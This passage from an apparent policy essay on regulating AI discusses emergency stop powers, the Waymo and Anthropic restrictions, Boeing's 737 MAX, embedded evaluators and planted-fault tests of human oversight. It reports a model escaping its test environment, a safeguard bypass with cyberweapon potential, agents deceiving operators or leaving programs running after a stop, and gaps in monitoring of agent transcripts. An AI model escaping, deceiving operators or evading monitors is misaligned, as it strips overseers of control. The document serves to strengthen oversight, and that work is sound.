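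Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the loss, so the risk of losing money already gave Knight a much stronger reason to be careful than any likely fine did. This suggests that larger fines alone would not have prevented the accident. The rule required the right result, but it left Knight to assess whether its controls could achieve that result and did not expressly require anyone to be able to disconnect a faulty system.

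European rules that took effect in 2018 are more specific, requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. An AI statute can go further and require the limit to trigger the stop automatically. If Knight's $2 million limit had halted the router, staff could have looked for the fault after trading stopped.

### Stops that nobody has to order

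American stock markets also have circuit breakers, which halt trading in every share when the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. No one has to decide whether the fall is serious enough. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%, unless the market is about to close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

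Because a circuit breaker's thresholds are public and trigger a halt automatically, nobody can lobby an official to wait. But a circuit breaker responds only to what it measures. Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10% while barely affecting the market as a whole, so a market-wide breaker would not have stopped them. Exchanges now also use price limits for individual stocks.

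A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced stock market circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Many observers thought the small gap between the two thresholds encouraged investors to sell before the market closed. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

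For AI agents, automatic stops suit anything software can count reliably, such as payments, deleted files or money spent. An automatic stop for deception would have to rely on a rough indicator, because whether an agent has deceived its operator is a matter of judgement. That stop should be brief, and a person should then decide whether the agent can continue.

### Cruise, Waymo and the regulator's powers

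Regulators need the power to act when a company won't stop its own system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, has used this power against two companies in different ways.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally a safe state for a car after a collision, but here it made her injuries worse. Whoever defines a safe state therefore has to specify when that state would be dangerous.

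Cruise met the DMV the next day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. Cruise later admitted that it had given a false report to federal safety regulators.

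A statute can make such a dispute much less likely by requiring the company to hand over a complete copy of the recording within 24 hours, with a signed description of everything the vehicle did, and by allowing the regulator to suspend the permit if either is missing. Otherwise, the regulator may still be working out what the company has told it during the days when it most needs to act.

The DMV's action against Waymo in November 2026 was narrower. On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were blocking traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways but let them keep serving city streets. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from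 California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department found Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return to the freeways, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

The restriction applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so Waymo cannot continue the same driving by calling it testing. The company responded by pausing driverless freeway trips outside California too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

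Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the incidents. According to the company's own published analyses, its cars also have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, a complete ban could have moved passengers to ordinary cars and caused more injuries than it prevented. The narrower restriction dealt with the known hazard with much less disruption.

But milder measures had already failed. Waymo had paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars responded to construction zones, and the DMV said the November incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. A clause should therefore specify what happens if a restriction doesn't work, and define the test for resuming operations as precisely as possible. "Sufficient evidence" could mean, for example, that the cars stop correctly at 200 staged road closures the company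 has not seen beforehand.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used an export law to force a company to withdraw two AI models, because no law gave it a specific power over dangerous models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published in Lawfare, describes the episode. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

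The department did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it probably sent an "is informed" letter, which can immediately require a company to obtain an export licence, without public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the model stays on the company's computers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether the export rules were a "strained fit".

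The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as narrow and said it revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic added that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

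On 26 June the US government let selected partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

An executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Yet OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic would not treat a government request as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) adds that the government still has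 not published its supposedly voluntary framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. The table compares the June order with the restriction on Waymo and with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026.

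| | California's restriction on Waymo | The June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public finding of imminent hazard, with the incidents named | "National security", without specific details | The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a listed type of incident has occurred |
| Scope | Driverless trips on freeways | Foreign nationals' access; in practice, everyone's | Action in proportion to the incident |
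| How it ends | Waymo proves its cars can cope | No public condition or date | No condition or date |
| Appeal | The company can demand a hearing | No process set out publicly; export law excludes most ordinary judicial review | Petition within 48 hours, reply within five days; petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days |

Without a stated trigger, Anthropic could not tell what fix would satisfy the government, and its competitors could not tell what to avoid. Outsiders also could not check whether the government was treating companies equally. Just Security, a law and policy publication, found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The two were already in a legal dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. With no end date, customers did not know whether to wait or switch suppliers. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a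 technology industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off. Because there was no neutral person to examine the evidence, the public never learned which side was right about the danger.

In the government's defence, a country can't always wait for its legislature when a new danger appears, and this order lasted less than three weeks. The need to act quickly is a reason to write the power into law before the next emergency. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to supply the standards and procedure.

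The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large companies to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from running or shut it down. Once a company confirmed that it had carried out an emergency order, the government would have to verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to a backup, but the Secretary would only have to consider requiring them. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for emergency orders.

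The Kill Switch bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the bill followed the escape of an unreleased model from OpenAI's test environment in July. The bill applies to technology that a company makes available to others, and its list of incidents excludes those during structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, but the model was still unreleased. Adding "including systems that the company uses or tests internally" would close most of this gap.

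### What stopping a system cannot do

A regulator cannot recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control at that point but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them in the right places. A regulator might, for example, order large cloud companies to stop hosting a dangerous model, which would make it less accessible but would not remove private copies. Intervention is fully effective only before publication, so a statute could require developers to test a powerful model and notify the regulator before they release its weights.

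Other services may also depend on the system. If a regulator withdraws software that looks for bleeding in head scans, every hospital that uses it will need enough radiologists to read that night's scans unaided. If a benefits agency has to switch off a fraud detector, the safe fallback is to keep paying the people it flagged while officers check their cases. Suspending all those payments would hurt the people the law was meant to protect. The deployer should write down the fallback and practise it before relying on the system. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout June, so some of its customers could at least switch to an older one.

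Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If it is moving patients' records between databases and stops after deleting the old copies but before saving the new ones, the records are lost. Engineers can avoid this by making the agent save and check each new copy before deleting the old one. Programs that the agent has started on other computers may keep running after it stops, so the company needs a list of them and a way to end them.

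Human overseers are limited most by how quickly they can respond. A legislator can account for this by working backwards from the loss people are willing to accept. If a bank can tolerate €100,000 of wrong payments and its duty officer needs five minutes to respond, its AI agent should be able to pay out no more than €20,000 a minute without approval. The bank's payment software should enforce that limit, not the agent, because a faulty agent might exceed it.

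### Asking a court first, or acting first

A legislature has to decide whether it would rather risk regulators stopping a safe system, as Anthropic believes happened in June 2026, or stopping a dangerous one too late. In March 2019, for example, the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner only after a second fatal crash, when most other countries had already done so.

A law can reduce wrongful shutdowns by requiring the regulator to persuade a judge first. The regulator then has to produce evidence, the company gets a chance to reply, and it becomes harder for a government to punish a company it dislikes. In the United States, free speech also matters. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include constitutional protections for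 speech.

The case for letting a regulator act before a court rules is that harm can spread while lawyers prepare their arguments, and that a judge may know less about the system than the regulator does. But American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, although a judge who decides that quickly may hear only one side.

American workplace law contains both approaches. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area at once, and the mine operator can challenge the order afterwards. A factory inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn people and recommend that the government ask a court for an order. Many factory owners will fix the problem when asked, but if one refuses, the inspector cannot force them to fix it until a judge acts.

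A rough calculation can help regulators choose between pausing an AI system and restricting it more narrowly. Suppose that a pause costs users $20 million a day, and that the system would do $400 million of damage a day if it were dangerous. Pausing it while a court considers the case is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 5% (20 divided by 400). If the possible damage is only $25 million a day, the chance has to exceed 80%. A restriction that costs $2 million a day and prevents the same $400 million of damage is worthwhile above 0.5%. Regulators can therefore impose narrow restrictions on much weaker evidence than they would need for a pause.

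The calculation leaves out the danger that a government will misuse the power. The regulator should therefore be able to act before a court hearing only for a short time and only on triggers listed in the statute. The regulator would give written reasons with the order, and a court would hear the company within days. The order would lapse after 14 days unless the court extended it. Where harm builds up slowly, as with biased hiring software, the regulator usually has time to go to court first.

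A company that loses two weeks of sales to a mistaken order will reasonably want compensation. If every mistake led to full compensation, regulators would wait until they were nearly certain before acting, as they would if they could only order a shutdown. Without any compensation, they could be careless at other people's expense. A legislature could provide limited compensation when a court finds that the regulator had no reasonable grounds for the order, and none when the regulator acted sensibly on evidence that later proved wrong.

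## Giving the regulator staff, access and independence

A regulator that has the power to withdraw an AI agent based on two banks' logs needs staff who can read those logs. Without them, the legislature has created compliance only on paper. New York City's law on hiring software had this weakness, and the city department missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found.

Legislatures often create oversight duties before funding them. Just Security's *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails* reports that in its fiscal year 2025 budget request, the US Department of Homeland Security sought $9.9 million for its chief AI officer's new office, out of a total of $107 billion. The article argues that safeguards in a statute are much harder for a later president to undo or defund than those in an executive order.

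The table lists five things that a statute can secure. The clauses in the last column are illustrations.

| What to secure | Existing example | Clause for an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, recovers most of its budget from the firms it regulates | Each frontier developer pays a yearly fee that covers the cost of inspecting it |
| Pay and hiring | The SEC may pay more than the ordinary federal scale | The regulator may pay technical staff up to twice the civil-service maximum |
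| Access | NRC inspectors may enter a plant as freely as its employees | Inspectors may enter any office or data centre without notice, use internal tools and speak to any employee in private |
| Protected reporting | California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities | No employer may punish a person for giving safety information to the regulator or to an evaluator it has approved |
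| Job moves | For two years, an airline may not send a former FAA inspector who oversaw it to represent it before the agency | Former inspectors may not work for a developer they inspected for one year, and receive half pay if this leaves them without a job |

### How the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must certify a new airliner design before airlines can fly it. American law lets the agency delegate much of the checking, and at large manufacturers a unit of the company's own employees approves designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and managed the roughly 1,500 members of its unit, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

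Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as an update of a 1960s airliner. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added flight-control software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, so a single faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

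In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but important parts of the agency did not. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. The panel thought that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have demanded a closer study. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed believed that it operated only in rare, high-speed conditions.

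According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (September 2020), four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test that none of them reported to the agency. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. Boeing had a commercial reason to downplay MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

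On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX activated MCAS more than 20 times after take-off from Jakarta. The pilots, whose manual did not mention the software, kept counteracting it until they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors, including maintenance errors and MCAS's reliance on one sensor. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, although the agency estimated that December that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

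On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. US airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until December 2020.

The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification and to ground the fleet. Before the first crash, it didn't know enough to see why it should use that power. After the crash, it had an alarming risk estimate and still chose to wait. Better access to Boeing's files would not have changed that decision.

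The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 dealt mainly with the first failure. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves the members of the company's unit individually, and the company may not interfere with their work or stop them from talking to the agency. The Act also restricts the delegation of new and unusual safety-critical features, extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and authorises $27 million a year to recruit specialists.

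These reforms concentrated on design, but the next serious failure was in manufacturing. The panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in 2024 was missing four bolts that Boeing's workers had not put back after a repair. FAA administrator Michael Whitaker told senators that the agency had been "too focused on paperwork audits and not focused enough on inspections".

### Why regulators delegate anyway

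Delegation has a respectable record. The FAA and its predecessors have used it for decades, and between 2009 and the end of 2024 no large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, estimated that it would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. An expert committee that the transport secretary appointed after the 737 MAX crashes also judged the system sound, though it recommended improvements. A company's engineers know its product best, and a government engineer who checks every bracket has less time for a novel system like MCAS.

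An AI regulator would likewise waste its few experts' time by repeating every test that a developer runs. But it can delegate work safely only if it understands enough to choose which tasks to keep, and if the people doing the delegated work can speak to it freely. A sensible statute would let developers' staff run routine tests but have the regulator test anything new, such as the first model that can work unsupervised for a week.

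### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They work there every day, watch repairs and control-room operations, attend meetings and read the plant's records. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

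Inspectors stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they do not become too attached to it. The NRC pays their salaries and recovers the cost from the industry through a yearly fee of about $5 million per reactor and charges for particular services. Operators cannot withhold the fee because they dislike a report, or choose a friendlier inspector, so they lack the power that the Gujarat factories had over their auditors.

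### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 two AI companies promised outside evaluators access that sounds similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving them ongoing "employee-like access", and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

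A good technical reason to work from inside is that evaluators can test a model during its development. Outside evaluators have often tested one only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator.

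Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six have company equipment, desks and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November, on narrower terms, with METR, Apollo and two research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

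| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Company's commitment | Six-week agreement |
| Who picks the people | NRC | Anthropic chose METR | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval |
| Access | Like a plant employee's | Like an internal risk assessor's | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | NRC publishes, except for protected information | No veto on findings, but Anthropic decides what falls within agreed categories for redaction | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
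| If the company refuses | Penalties, or loss of the licence | METR can say so publicly | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee, and say so publicly |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The point about standards is fair, but OpenAI had promised employee-level access and did not need an industry standard to provide it.

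The Anthropic arrangement has already produced a finding that the company might not have volunteered. METR used private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

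A companion study shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but its opening note discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

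A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. On 4 December 2026 White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused because the missing material was commercially sensitive. He accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in keeping research methods from competitors, but this does not explain why an official bound to secrecy should not see them. Under a statute modelled on the nuclear rules, government inspectors would have seen the evidence from the start and could have insisted on the cancelled check.

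When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent, have desks in banks because the government requires it. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

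### The state's own experts

Three public bodies do most of the equivalent work in Europe and the United States. The figures for their size are approximate and apply to the dates given.

| Body | Size | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025); initial budget of €46.5 million (2024) | Yes. Since August 2026 the Commission can demand documents and access to general-purpose models, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
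| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (2025) | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | No; it relies on agreements with companies |

Only some of the AI Office's staff work on the most capable models, since the office also promotes AI research and coordinates the rest of the Act. The companies they oversee employ thousands of people. OpenAI's reported revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so it took in as much as AISI's yearly budget roughly every two and a half days. Even METR, a non-profit, secured commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. That money may have to last several years, but it is seven times what Congress allotted to CAISI's predecessor.

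Pay makes recruitment harder. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, while Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. No government will match the industry's largest pay packages, but none has to, because some experts will accept less money for public work, as AISI's recruitment shows. Still, the gap cannot be so wide that only the wealthy or the very committed apply.

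A competent inspectorate would be cheap by the industry's standards. A country with five frontier developers might station four inspectors at each and employ another 25 testing specialists and 15 lawyers and investigators, for a total of 60 people. At $400,000 each, including offices and equipment, they would cost $24 million a year, or $4.8 million per developer, which is about the yearly regulatory fee for one American nuclear reactor. Computing power for the regulator's own tests would cost extra, but a statute could require developers to supply it.

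### Protecting people who speak up

Inspectors cannot be in every meeting, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look. At Boeing, people who knew about the simulator test said nothing to the FAA. A dispute at OpenAI shows that the position of AI employees is unclear.

On 1 October 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking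 to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three worry that the affair has made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The law also leaves a gap in whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects a developer's safety staff when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. It does not protect reports to a private evaluator such as METR, even if the company invited the evaluator in. As private evaluators take on more oversight, a statute should also protect reports to those the regulator has approved.

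Companies need to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, so an employee's belief that a disclosure served safety should not be enough on its own to protect them. The law can provide a secure channel and protect only disclosures that a person reasonably thinks are relevant to safety. If the company dismisses someone who has used the channel, it should have to show an independent tribunal that it would have dismissed them anyway. The tribunal needs a deadline and the power to reinstate the employee while it decides, as the US Labor Department can in aviation cases. Otherwise a company with good lawyers can prolong the case until a researcher who has lost a salary has to give up.

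### Could outside experts replace a state's own?

Some legislators will wonder why the state should compete for scarce experts when METR and similar groups already employ them. Outside groups can hire quickly, pay more than a ministry and change their methods without new regulations. METR's investigators exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that no government body had reported.

But someone in government has to decide which outsiders to trust. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two reputable evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a regulator without experts would have no basis for choosing between them. It also could not tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or a weak argument. The FAA had this problem with MCAS. Capable people worked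 on its behalf, but too few of its own staff knew enough to question the work they were given.

Outside experts also cannot order companies to act. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research itself expects embedded evaluations to achieve little if the findings do not influence companies' decisions. The practical answer is for the state to assign and pay outside evaluators as it would auditors, and to keep enough experts of its own to check their work and act on it.

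### When capable regulators serve the industry

Critics of strong regulators warn of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. Expertise can make this more likely, because the people who understand an industry have often worked in it, or hope to. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In late 2001 the NRC let the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which had resident inspectors, postpone a safety shutdown. The agency's inspector general later concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner's finances. The bank supervisors whom Amodei cites have the same problem. After the 2008 financial crisis the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from David Beim, a finance professor, who found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks.

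Private evaluators are at least as exposed to conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the METR team at Anthropic discussed a role with the company, received a job offer during the talks, and declined it. METR was right to disclose this and have a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but no law required it to.

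An agency that cannot check a company's claims has to accept them, so keeping the regulator ignorant would not prevent capture. Rotating staff and requiring a waiting period before they join the industry help, within limits. A five-year ban would deter most good applicants, and the prospect of a later job does not always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies had, if anything, pursued their cases harder. It also helps if the inspector who works beside a company's staff does not decide on penalties, and if the agency publishes both the inspector's recommendation and the final decision, so that anyone can see when a manager has overruled the inspector.

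Independence from the government also matters, especially where the government runs the system, as with Robodebt. A statute can give the regulator's head a fixed term and allow dismissal only for stated reasons, but this protection may fail. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without citing any of the grounds listed in the law. A legislature can reduce the damage by requiring inspectors to send serious findings directly to a legislative committee when they send them to their own superiors.

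## Testing whether the oversight works

The most direct way to test a benefits agency's debt officers is to give them some incorrect debts to review and count how many they catch. An inspector can confirm that the agency employs enough officers, trains them and lets them cancel a debt, but the officers may still approve incorrect debts.

### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking the duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the company has told its overseers about automation bias, trained them and fitted a stop button. This is quick and cheap, and a small firm can see what it has to do, but it does not show that the overseers catch problems. The list also has no natural end, since someone can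 always add another item about the overseers' skills or the length of their shifts.

In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set period while examiners record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and overrule the system correctly. This produces direct evidence, but the test requires people who know how to design and interpret such studies. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test.

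Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss the most dangerous case, where the checklist gives a clear but wrong result, as it would have at Knight Capital. It is safer to require a checklist for every high-risk system and add a test wherever a missed error could seriously hurt someone. The test can be simpler than much of the research Langer and colleagues have in mind, which compares oversight designs, because a regulator mostly needs to know whether one particular team catches errors.

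Some duties are hard to test because they have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that a system cannot satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. When a bias shows up only across thousands of job applications, an examiner can give the company's analysts a month of data with a known skew against older applicants and see whether they report it.

### How to run a planted-fault test

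The benefits clause already called for a planted-fault test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research report, gives two American precedents. Airport security managers project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they do not know. A test for the benefits agency could run as follows.

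1. The examiner collects errors that the software has really made, from appeals, incident reports and near misses, and adds a few that specialists fear. Two people separately confirm the right answer to each case.
2. The examiner hides these cases among the officers' ordinary work. Officers know that tests happen, but not when or which cases are false.
3. The agency's computer blocks any letter or debt that a planted case would produce. The examiner keeps a list of the cases and removes every one afterwards.
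4. The examiner counts the errors that officers catch and measures the time until someone corrects each one. The examiner also counts how many correct debts the officers wrongly reject.
5. The examiner gives the missed cases to other officers and tells them to look for a mistake.
6. The agency repeats the test every six months, and whenever it changes the software, the screen or the caseload.

The fifth step borrows from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a procedure for checking AI judgement in science. It compares performance under neutral instructions with performance under an explicit request to audit. If officers asked to audit find the errors, those given neutral instructions probably lacked time or attention. If officers asked to audit also miss the errors, they probably need better training or information.

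Testing oversight with planted faults may cause harm even when the overseer responds correctly. For example, a radiologist who spots a bleed planted in a scan may call a surgeon away from a real patient, so the examiner has to intercept the call. To test oversight of AI agents, the examiner can plant flawed code in a copy of the system that is not connected to the real one.

Faults planted to test a reviewer should be rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An examiner who plants many faults will therefore overestimate the share that the reviewer catches in ordinary work, where faults are rare.

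Pistillo and colleagues want frontier developers to test their whole review process by measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, but staff read only about 50. Apollo has tested the automatic monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. Apollo would probably benefit from more demand for such tests, but Anthropic itself has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step.

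### How many faults are enough

Suppose a law requires officers to catch at least 90% of errors. If their true rate is 90%, the chance that they catch two planted errors in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance that they catch 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. A team with a true rate of 90% or lower would therefore catch all 29 less than one time in twenty. When a team does catch all 29, statisticians say they have 95% confidence that its true rate is above 90%.

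Each miss makes the test longer, and a stricter standard makes it much longer.

| Planted faults missed | Faults needed to show at least 90% detection | Faults needed to show at least 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
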